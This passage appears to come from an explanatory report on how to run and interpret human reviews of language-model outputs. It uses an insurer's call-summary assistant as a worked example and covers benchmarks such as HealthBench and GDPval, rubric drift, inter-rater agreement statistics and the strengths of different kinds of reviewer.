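Rating was the cheapest method. Popp and colleagues estimate that comparing the eight texts reliably would take 13 people and €69 with a rating scale, but 187 people and €2,297 with pairwise comparison. These estimates are rough because the groups were small. The times aren't fully comparable either, because people who used best-worst scaling judged only two qualities, while everyone else judged ten. Pairwise comparison would still be slow, though, because eight texts make 28 pairs.

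The interviews are probably the most useful part of the study. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the work tedious, and some began to skim. Nine of the 20 had trouble deciding whether a text was "honest", partly because honesty seemed to depend on what the writer intended. People struggled to tell readability from fluency, even with written definitions of both. They rarely used the comment boxes until reminded, but they readily explained their decisions in conversation. The insurer could therefore use a few criteria that reviewers can tell apart, and sit with the reviewers while they try them.

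### HealthBench: physicians write the rubrics

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, is a very large rubric checklist for testing how well models answer health questions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth from -10 to 10 points, and a reply's score is the share of the available points it earns. The physicians wrote the criteria, but OpenAI uses a model, GPT-4.1, to check which ones a reply meets.

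OpenAI checked this automatic grader against physicians, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the data. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether a reply met a particular criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Since 94% of cases were judged by only two physicians, most disagreements were one against one.

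Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader who always chose "met" would often agree with them. OpenAI therefore used macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" judgements and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the topic. On this measure, GPT-4.1 agreed with a physician about as well as another physician would. The check covered only 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of physician-written criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

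Some of the disagreement appears to come from the test material. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, and on 13% where the conversation was clear, whether or not the medicine was uncertain.

The rubric should specify whether hinting at something is enough to meet a criterion. Newer medical benchmarks suggest that reviewers may otherwise disagree. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of Chinese physicians on 82,500 decisions about whether a reply met a criterion. Many of their sharpest disagreements concerned replies that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. In *MedRealMM* (2026), physicians and an automated judge agreed less often about whether a reply contained something desirable than about whether it contained something bad. Reviewers could likewise disagree about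 whether a summary that says only that the caller "slipped and saw a doctor" meets the insurer's criterion "mentions the injury".

In April 2026, OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, for the consultations, documentation and medical research that clinicians do themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from doctors who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations are over-represented by a factor of 3.5. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored 59.0, while answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI designed the test and makes the winning product, though it has published the data so that others can check.

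Before launching that product, OpenAI also had doctors try it in their daily clinical work. Over 6,924 conversations, the doctors rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. A score of 59 and a pass rate of 99.6% can both be right. The pass rate comes from ordinary use, and a doctor can call an answer safe even if it leaves out half of what an ideal answer would contain. The benchmark deducts points for those gaps, and OpenAI chose its questions for their difficulty. A manager who saw only the score would get a very different impression of the product from one who saw only the pass rate.

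### GDPval: professionals compare work blind

OpenAI used pairwise comparison for longer pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation received the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked them. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task in the subset three times and three people graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

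Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models tested at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human work. Pairs of experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a winner and the other called a tie. Choosing winners by coin toss would give 50% agreement. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend the human comparison and do not treat the automated grader as a full substitute.

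The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the file names but left style and content alone. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model could have favoured it or marked it down.

A win rate counts a slightly dull report and a dangerous diagnosis equally, as one loss each. In a further test, the researchers took tasks that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad its work was. The most common answer was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's.

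The experts also explained their choices in writing, and the researchers grouped the explanations. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. The researchers then wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and inspect its pages as images. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The researchers could tell from the written reasons what to fix, whereas van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees often had scores that they couldn't act on.

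Later evaluations based on GDPval keep its tasks but replace the professional graders with automated ones. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA that grades the 220 tasks automatically, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, the judge is the model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It compares each piece of work with the expert's without seeing who produced it, and the researchers balance the order in which the two appear. These precautions address some kinds of bias, but they don't establish that the judge agrees with professionals. The 66% agreement reported in the original study was for a different grader.

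### How to run the review

A good format won't help if the reviewers see the wrong outputs or interpret the instructions differently. The insurer should start with a random sample of the real calls it has received. It can add more of the kinds that worry it, such as calls about injuries or on bad lines, but it should report those results separately. Otherwise its overall score, like HealthBench Professional's score on deliberately hard cases, won't be an estimate of performance in ordinary use.

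Before anyone writes criteria, someone who knows claims should check perhaps 50 summaries against their calls and briefly note every error. Grouping the notes gives a list of the errors this assistant actually makes, such as wrong dates, missing injuries or invented promises of payment. The rubric should start from that list and give each criterion a definition, an example that passes, an example that fails, and a ruling on at least one borderline case.

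The next step is a pilot. The work of Mei and colleagues is a useful model because reading papers for missing details resembles reading summaries for errors. Two of them independently applied their draft criteria to five papers, discussed every disagreement and revised the draft. They did this four times. They then spent three weeks training the other coders, who all marked the same ten papers, compared their answers with the lead researchers', discussed the differences one to one, and marked another five. Each person received a separate batch only after this training. One of the leads later rechecked 105 papers that others had coded.

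Three weeks is more than most product teams will spend. But if both of the insurer's reviewers spent even an afternoon marking the same 20 summaries and comparing notes, they would learn whether they agree on what a missing injury means. Those 20 summaries should stay out of the final count, since the reviewers will have already discussed them.

Reviewers should not know which system wrote a summary. If the insurer is comparing its assistant with handlers' own notes, it can put both in the same layout and remove names. Experience from GDPval suggests asking reviewers afterwards whether they could guess the source. If they usually could, the comparison wasn't really blind. Each reviewer should also get the summaries in a different random order, so that the same calls don't always come up late in the day, when reviewers are tired. In pairwise comparisons, each system's summary should appear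 first in half of the pairs.

Reviewers work separately and write a sentence explaining each rejection. Once both have finished, they can settle their disagreements. Suppose they both accept 160 of the 200 summaries, both reject 20, and disagree about the other 20. The acceptance rate is 80% if one rejection is enough to fail a summary, and 90% if one acceptance is enough to pass it. Two reviewers who disagree can't form a majority, so they have to discuss each case or bring in a third person. If discussion leads them to reject ten of the 20, the rate is 85%. The insurer should choose the rule before it sees the marks, and it should keep the original marks because the ones settled in discussion don't show how often the reviewers first agreed.

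### When reviewers change their criteria

Even trained reviewers with a good rubric will change their criteria as they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built a tool that helps people grade a model's outputs and write automatic checks for them, and watched nine industry practitioners use it. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. They added criteria when they met new kinds of failure, and reinterpreted existing ones to fit what the model tended to do.

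Nine people using one tool can't show how common this is, but the finding fits other evidence. Some participants in Popp and colleagues' study added their own criteria in their comments, despite having ten on the page. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees built his criteria gradually from a list of what he liked and disliked.

A reviewer's standards can drift because she comes to understand the task better, as when she realises at summary 80 that injuries matter. They can also slip, as when she has seen so many clumsy sentences that she stops objecting to them. In both cases, her marks no longer mean the same thing throughout the sample. If she starts rejecting summaries that omit injuries and never goes back to the first 79, the assistant will seem to get worse halfway through.

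If people learn what they want by reading outputs, their first definition of a quality will be wrong. This is a problem for Wallach and colleagues' advice to define a quality before building the instruments to measure it. The insurer can address this by using two samples. It lets its criteria change freely while people read the first, then fixes the rubric and applies it to the second, which nobody has read. The release decision uses only the results from the second sample.

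Each rubric should have a version number, a date and a list of what changed and why, and each mark should record which version the reviewer used. Suppose reviewers can accept a summary that omits an injury under version 1 but must reject it under version 2. If they accepted 90% of summaries in March using version 1 and 80% in June using version 2, the insurer can't tell whether the assistant got worse. It can find out by keeping a fixed set of, say, 40 old summaries and having reviewers mark them under both versions. If acceptance on that set is also about ten points lower under version 2, the new rule probably explains the drop.

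A drawback of keeping the rubric fixed is that a reviewer may find a serious problem in the second sample that no criterion covers. She should record it separately and leave it for the next version of the rubric. But if the assistant has promised a customer money that the policy doesn't provide, the insurer should delay the release even if the rubric doesn't cover such promises.

### What published evaluations leave out

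The study by Mei and colleagues suggests that researchers seldom describe their reviews in this much detail. The team used language models to search 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025 for those in which people had judged long generated texts. They took a sample of 356 from 2024 and 2025, confirmed by hand that 284 qualified, and checked each of these for 20 details that a reader would need to repeat or interpret the evaluation. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16. The median was 7, only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20.

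| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Which qualities people judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs judged | 85% |
| Number of reviewers | 77% |
| Instructions given to reviewers | 52% |
| Why the researchers chose those qualities | 52% |
| How far reviewers agreed | 46% |
| Where the researchers found the reviewers | 35% |
| How they settled disagreements | 31% |
| How they ensured the quality of the judgements | 22% |
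| Statistical uncertainty of the result | 10% |
| Removal of careless judgements | 6% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

The marking was lenient in giving papers credit for any information about an item, however thin, but harsh in counting details that didn't apply to a study as missing. The figures also depend on the coders' judgement. The paper gives their agreement on yes-or-no questions as 81% in one place and 73% in another, so small differences between rows of the table mean little.

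Suppose the insurer reports only that reviewers found 85% of 200 summaries acceptable. Readers can't tell whether a summary that omitted an injury passed, because they haven't seen the reviewers' instructions. They don't know how often the two reviewers agreed, so they can't tell whether the two applied similar standards. They also don't know how disputes were settled, and different rules could have turned the same marks into anything from 80% to 90%. Without a margin of error, a manager may treat a rise from 85% to 88% as progress when chance could account for it.

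These are academic papers, and companies may do better or worse. Conference papers have limited space, so some researchers may have trained their reviewers carefully without mentioning it. Companies publish few of their evaluations, and Reiter observes that they tend to publish only those that make their products look good. Nobody has checked a comparable sample of internal company reports. A company needs these details even if it publishes nothing, because the people who ran the first review may have left by the time it tests the next version of its product.

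## How closely do reviewers agree, and what does disagreement show?

Fewer than half of the research papers that Mei and colleagues examined reported how far their reviewers agreed. A company that does report it has to choose among several statistics, which can give very different values for the same marks. Suppose the insurer's two reviewers have marked all 200 summaries, with these results:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
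|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 160 | 15 | 175 |
| First reviewer rejects | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 175 | 25 | 200 |

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of outputs that both reviewers marked the same way. Here it is (160 + 10) / 200, or 85%. Percent agreement can be high by chance, because two reviewers who accept nearly every output will agree on most of them even without listening to the calls. Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 all try to correct for chance agreement.

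### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, compares the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Cohen calculated *P*ₑ by assuming that each reviewer accepts her actual share of items but chooses them at random. Each of the insurer's reviewers accepted 87.5% of the summaries. By chance, they would both accept a given summary with probability 0.875 × 0.875, or 0.7656, and both reject it with probability 0.125 × 0.125, or 0.0156. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.7812. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31, so the reviewers' agreement was about 31% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

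Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the share of outputs on which the reviewers disagreed, here 0.15. The expected disagreement, *D*ₑ, is the probability that two marks drawn at random from all 400 (350 acceptances and 50 rejections) differ, which is 2 × 350 × 50 / (400 × 399), or 0.219. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.219, or about 0.32. Alpha is close to kappa here, but it also works with more than two reviewers, with ratings on a scale, and when reviewers have skipped some outputs.

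Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, the estimate is

*P*ₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the share of all marks that are acceptances. The insurer's π is 0.875, so *P*ₑ is 0.2188 and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.2188) / (1 − 0.2188), or about 0.81. The statistician Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, sets out his objection to kappa in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of his handbook. Cohen's calculation gives a probability of agreement only if the two sets of marks are independent, and the marks of two people who have listened to the same call usually aren't. Some of their agreement may be luck, but certainly not all of it.

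### Why the same marks give 0.31 and 0.81

When reviewers accept half of the summaries, kappa and AC1 both estimate chance agreement at 0.5. As bad outputs become rarer and reviewers accept nearly all of the summaries, kappa's estimate rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. Suppose the reviewers had both accepted 85 summaries, both rejected 85, and disagreed on 30, with each reviewer accepting 15 of those. They would still have agreed on 85%, but kappa and AC1 would both be 0.70.

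Kappa can fall to zero even when reviewers almost always agree. For *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two people rated AI models that process satellite and map data. On one attribute they agreed about 13 of 14 models, but kappa was 0.00. Kappa is also zero whenever only one reviewer gives every output the same mark, as happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media. For example, if the second reviewer accepts everything, the two agree only on the outputs the first reviewer accepts. Cohen's formula expects the same rate of agreement by chance, so kappa is zero.

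This behaviour is known as the kappa paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) consider it a reason to use AC1 in every case. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials, partly by whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three gave the same answer for 84% of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88.

But AC1 can overstate how well reviewers agree. If the insurer's reviewers each accepted 87.5% of the summaries at random, they would agree on about 78% of them. Kappa would be about 0, but AC1 would be about 0.72, which makes the real reviewers' AC1 of 0.81 much less impressive.

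Since the insurer wants to catch bad summaries, it should look first at agreement on the rejected ones. Each reviewer rejected 25 summaries, 10 of them the same, so agreement on this class is 2 × 10 / (25 + 25), or 40%. When one reviewer rejects a summary, the other also rejects it only four times in ten. Random marking would produce 12.5%, so the reviewers are doing better than chance, though not well. The same calculation for accepted summaries gives 91%, and most of the 85% overall agreement comes from easy agreement about good summaries. Because the two reviewers rejected only 40 different summaries between them, the true figure for rejections could be from about 25% to 57%.

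A claims manager now listens to the calls behind the 30 disputed summaries and judges 15 acceptable and 15 unacceptable, bringing the totals to 175 acceptable and 25 unacceptable. Suppose the first reviewer had rejected eight of the 15 that the manager rejects, and the second reviewer the other seven. The first reviewer then caught 18 of the 25 unacceptable summaries and the second caught 17, so either one alone would have let through seven or eight.

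The low kappa is a useful warning here. Kappa was less informative about the satellite and map models because nearly all of them received the same score. When a sample contains almost no bad items, no statistic can show whether the reviewers would recognise one. The insurer could test this by adding some summaries with known errors, as long as it leaves them out of the acceptance rate. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) suggests reporting two or more statistics. With two reviewers and two labels, the insurer can publish the four counts, and anyone can calculate the agreement statistics from them.

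### Ratings on a scale

Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, so when reviewers rate outputs from 1 to 5, it ignores how far apart their ratings are. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how closely reviewers agree on numerical scores. It estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs, rather than from differences between reviewers or random error. An ICC of 0.27 means that about 27% of the variation comes from differences between outputs.

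The ICC has several versions, and a result means little unless the team specifies which one it used. Some versions measure only whether reviewers put outputs in the same order. If one reviewer always scores a point lower than the other, the two are still perfectly consistent by that measure. But if the insurer rejects every summary that scores below 3, it will reject different summaries depending on whose scores it uses, so it needs a version that measures absolute agreement.

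The team also has to choose whether to report the reliability of a single reviewer or of several reviewers' average. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated models' responses on several outcomes. For the interpretation outcome, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.51 for a single rater and 0.81 for the average of all four. A company can rely on the higher figure only if four people will score every output.

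The table is based largely on the recommendations of Geijer and colleagues.

| Statistic | Data it suits | Insurer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any labels, as a first look | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two reviewers, labels without an order | 0.31 |
| Weighted kappa | Two reviewers, ratings with an order | Same as kappa, since there are only two labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more reviewers, any scale, gaps allowed | 0.32 |
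| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more reviewers, labels without an order (AC2 covers ratings) | 0.81 |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, preferably from three or more reviewers on at least 30 outputs | Not calculated |

### What counts as good agreement

In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch attached words to ranges of kappa. They called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Researchers still use these bands, although *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch acknowledged they were arbitrary. Other authorities use different cutoffs. Krippendorff, for example, advises against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67, while Landis and Koch would call a kappa of 0.65 substantial.

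Applying the bands to AC1 adds confusion, because the insurer's marks would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. In a real example from *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder scored 0.565 ("moderate") on kappa and 0.757 ("substantial") on AC1. Geijer and colleagues consider the bands inappropriate for AC1. They also warn against comparing kappa values across studies except in broad terms, because kappa depends heavily on how common each label is.

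A better test is how much harm the disagreement would cause. The insurer may be able to accept a kappa of 0.31 if two people will read every summary and a manager will settle disputes, but probably not if one person will check each summary alone.

### How far trained experts agree

Training doesn't bring experts to full agreement. Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, had two education specialists score how well young adults resolved conflicts and managed projects in group chats with AI teammates. The specialists had a detailed rubric and went through several rounds of calibration, in which raters compare scores and discuss the differences. Their kappas still ranged from 0.45 to 0.64. Applying a rubric to a long conversation is much the same kind of work as reviewing a model's outputs, although these specialists were scoring people's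 skills.

Agreement also depends on the quality being judged. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts judged emotional support from language models. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. The last figure is very uncertain because only 60 cases were double-marked, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

In *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (Lu, Qu and Gurevych, 2026), two graduate students assessed machine-written comments on research papers. They agreed on whether the level of detail was right for 63% of comments, with an AC1 of 0.35. They agreed on whether the reasoning was adequate for 97%, with an AC1 of 0.97. The reasoning result covers only 35 comments, and such high and similar values suggest that nearly all of them received the same mark. It is therefore weak evidence that the students would agree about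 bad reasoning.

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases in HealthBench, and experts agreed 71% of the time in GDPval. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower agreement among three certified psychiatrists. After practising with a rubric together for 90 minutes, they separately rated 360 model-written replies to invented messages about mental health, scoring eight qualities from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for a single psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning hallucinations and suicide, where a bad reply could do great harm, and least about replies concerning ADHD.

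Interviews afterwards helped to explain the scores. One quality the psychiatrists scored was how clearly a reply set out the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the more lenient one gave a 4. Averaging their scores for those 163 replies gives 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

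Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. That may be true of the psychiatrists' opinions, but a company could still decide whether to require an explicit reminder and write the rule into the rubric. The psychiatrists would then probably agree about which replies contained a reminder, even if they disagreed about whether the rule was sensible.

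### Why reviewers disagree

The insurer's two reviewers could have disagreed on those 30 summaries for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates random disagreement, caused by passing inattention or fatigue, from systematic disagreement, caused by factors such as ambiguous instructions or a reviewer's stable habits. A first step is to check whether one reviewer is stricter. Each of the insurer's reviewers rejected 15 summaries that the other accepted, so neither is stricter overall. If the split had been 28 and 2, one of them would almost certainly be stricter. The psychiatrists did differ in this way, with the most lenient scoring higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%.

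Slips are mistakes that a reviewer would correct if somebody pointed them out. For example, she may miss a wrong date because she is tired, or click the wrong button. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a study in which people gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Shorter sessions and a second look at disputed cases should help. The insurer can measure the problem by giving each reviewer 20 summaries she has already marked, hiding her original marks, and counting how many she marks differently.

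Even careful reviewers can disagree when instructions are vague, for example, when the rubric doesn't specify whether leaving out an injury makes a summary unacceptable. A written ruling with an example fixes this. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the raters' disagreements on one dimension were all at the boundary between the same two levels, and they settled the matter by discussion before rating the remaining models. A simpler scale may also help, since Xu and Jurgens report that fine-grained ratings vary more between people than two-way labels do.

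Sometimes a reviewer lacks knowledge that the judgement requires, such as the date the customer's policy began. The insurer should give her the claim file, or pass the summary to someone who understands claims. Adding reviewers who lack the same knowledge could make things worse, because they may outvote the one person who has it.

Other disagreements remain after everyone has read carefully, understood the rules and seen the file. One reviewer prefers a two-sentence summary that a busy handler can read at a glance, while another wants every detail. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large collections of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in the first collection and 24% in the second. The researchers sampled these disagreements from each collection and allowed each one to have several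 causes. Differing tastes in length played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled cases respectively, and requests with more than one reasonable meaning in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which an annotator might miss or think unimportant, played a part in 14% and 24%.

Reviewers who compare open-ended answers can disagree because their tastes differ. The insurer's reviewers check facts, which leaves less room for taste, so slips and missed errors probably cause more of their disagreement. Where they do differ in taste, further training would only teach them to imitate each other. The head of claims could instead decide how long a summary should be, preferably after watching handlers use both short and long ones.

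It is hard to tell a mistake from a real difference of opinion by looking at the marks alone. *EVADE* (2025) describes an earlier project in which annotators explained their labels and then, in a second round, judged whether the explanations supported the labels. The insurer's reviewers already write a sentence about each rejection, so each could read the other's reasons and then keep or change her own mark. If she changes it, the original was probably a mistake. If both keep their marks, the insurer should check the instructions and the file, and then consider whether both opinions are reasonable.

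### A majority vote or the full spread of labels

Teams with three or more reviewers often keep the majority's label and discard the others. If five reviewers accept one summary unanimously and another by three votes to two, these teams record both as acceptable, and nobody can later tell which one was contested. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) argues that legitimate disagreement expresses the diversity of human values, and that datasets should preserve it for its own sake.

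Zhang and colleagues trained reward models, which use human judgements to learn how to score a system's outputs. One model, trained on labels combined across annotators, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two answers when annotators had agreed on the better one, and still predicted a gap of 1.34 points when they had strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every individual label wasn't enough to fix this. The researchers also had to redesign the model to predict a range of scores instead of a single one.

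A minority may also notice something that the majority can't. In van der Maden and colleagues' study, a young Black woman found a chatbot patronising. If she had been one of five testers voting on it, the others might easily have outvoted her.

Still, the insurer has to decide whether to give its handlers the assistant, and it can't apply its criterion without deciding which summaries count as failures. Xu and colleagues accept that some settings require a single decision, and suggest doing as courts do, which is to issue a binding majority ruling and record the dissenting opinions alongside it.

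The insurer can likewise base its decision on the adjudicated count, 175 acceptable summaries out of 200 (87.5%), and also report that 80% of the summaries satisfied both reviewers and 95% satisfied at least one. If the criterion were 90%, the assistant would fail, but managers would see that the result depended on how the insurer settled the disputes.

Keeping each reviewer's marks costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to throw them away. Paying five people to read each output, though, is probably worthwhile mainly for tone, offensiveness and other qualities on which reasonable users differ. Whether the caller said "Monday" is a question of fact, and the insurer should settle it by listening to the recording, however the reviewers voted.

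### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Agreement between reviewers is evidence only of reliability. Suppose the insurer's reviewers save time by comparing the summaries with the transcripts instead of the recordings. If the transcription software has turned "Monday" into "Sunday", both reviewers will agree that a summary with the wrong day is correct.

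A team can raise agreement by measuring something less useful. If the insurer replaced "the summary gives the correct day of the damage" with "the summary gives a day", its reviewers would rarely disagree, but they would no longer catch wrong dates.

Reviewers with the same background may also make the same mistakes. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) cites a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed after watching the same videotaped interviews. Close agreement among the Americans couldn't by itself have shown that their diagnoses were right.

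Separate scores don't always measure separate qualities. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study scored how severe the harm from a reply could be and how likely that harm was. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.91, which suggests that the psychiatrists were largely recording one overall impression of risk. Closer agreement among the psychiatrists on either score wouldn't have made the two scores more distinct.

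To check validity, the insurer needs evidence other than the reviewers' marks. The Babytalk project tested what readers decide, and the insurer could do the same by comparing the decisions of handlers who see only the summaries with those of colleagues who have listened to the calls. It should also recheck some of the 160 summaries that both reviewers accepted, since the claims manager looked only at the disputed ones.

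The existing marks give a rough idea of how many bad summaries both reviewers missed. Of the 18 that the first reviewer caught, the second also caught 10, or 56%. If she caught the same share of all the bad summaries, her total of 17 means the sample contains about 31, six more than the 25 the reviewers found between them. The real number is probably higher, because subtle errors are harder for both reviewers to catch.

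## Who is qualified to review, and how do reviewers go wrong?

The insurer's two reviewers probably both missed at least six bad summaries. Other reviewers might have caught some of them, because what reviewers notice depends on what they know and how they work. Companies use five main kinds of reviewer.

| Reviewer | Tends to notice | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert, such as a claims handler | Errors of substance and important omissions | Errors outside the expert's usual checks, and wording that confuses non-experts |
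| Trained in-house reviewer | Breaches of the rubric, and errors that a comparison with the source exposes | Errors that the rubric doesn't cover and that take professional knowledge to see |
| Crowd worker | Obvious errors in short texts, and how a text strikes an ordinary reader | Subtle errors, and facts buried in a long source |
| Developer | Technical faults, such as a failed search or cut-off text | Mistakes in the subject matter, and what users actually want |
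| End user | Whether the output helps with the task | Errors in anything the user can't check |

Most research compares experts with crowd workers or laypeople, so the entries for developers and in-house reviewers are less certain. *AlphaEval* found that developers do much of the testing at young companies, but few studies measure how well they do it.

### Crowd workers at trivago

The hotel search company trivago uses a language model to write highlights, which are very short summaries of what makes a hotel attractive. Schmidtová and colleagues hired 124 crowd workers through the online platform Prolific to check 496 highlights against the hotels' descriptions. The workers were native English speakers from Britain and the United States, and more than 90% of their earlier work on the platform had been approved. They marked any words that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against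 the description.

Each worker received ten highlights, of which eight were real cases and two were attention checks, hidden test items with an error that any careful reader should spot. One check advertised a Dubai hotel's views across the Hudson River. Two workers marked each real case.

The researchers took sensible precautions. They ran three pilots, handled long and short descriptions separately, and paid a bonus to workers who passed both checks. The project cost almost £800, and only 24% of the workers passed.

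Reviewers often marked too much. The company's own experts examined 60 of the marked passages, 20 for each type of error, and found nothing wrong in 32. Of the 28 real errors, 13 were unlikely to lead to complaints, and another 13 might lead to complaints but not to demands for compensation. Only two had a high business impact, meaning that customers would probably want compensation or that the company's reputation was at serious risk.

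Workers marked 42% of the highlights as containing an error. The true share is probably lower because many marks were false, but the experts looked only at marked words, so they wouldn't have found errors that the workers missed. The figure of two out of 60 also doesn't give the rate of serious errors, because the experts examined equal numbers of each type, although workers had marked far fewer highlights as incorrect than as misleading or uncheckable.

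False marks were more common with long descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers marked a fact as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. The two workers assigned to each highlight also seldom marked the same words. On a scale where 1 means identical marks, their overlap was 0.34 for long descriptions and 0.28 for short ones. Agreement was no worse on long descriptions, perhaps because both workers failed to find the same facts.

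The insurer's reviewers have to check summaries against a much longer source. A forty-minute call contains about 6,000 words at a normal speaking pace. If the caller mentions the plumber only in minute 31, a reviewer may reject a correct summary because she doesn't remember hearing about him. A searchable transcript with timestamps would let her find and replay the passage. But to notice that the summary leaves out an injury, she has to listen to the whole call, because she wouldn't know to search for it.

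Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgements. Their results justify caution, but no group of trained reviewers marked the same highlights, so we can't tell how much better trained reviewers would have done.

Crowd judgements were more useful in an earlier trivago dataset of 120 highlights. Thirty people judged each highlight as a whole, and 19 to 22 judgements per highlight remained after the researchers removed everyone who failed an attention check. The correlation of 0.63 between word overlap and human judgement comes from this dataset, not from the 496 highlights. A recent model that tests whether one text logically follows from another did slightly better, at 0.67, while an older model of the same kind reached only 0.08. Averaging about 20 judgements cancels out many individual mistakes, which averaging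 two can't do, but it doesn't remove a mistake that most of the 20 people share.

### Professional translators and the crowd

Machine translation research provided an early warning about crowd workers. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate the leading entries from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. The translators saw whole documents and marked each error with its type and severity.

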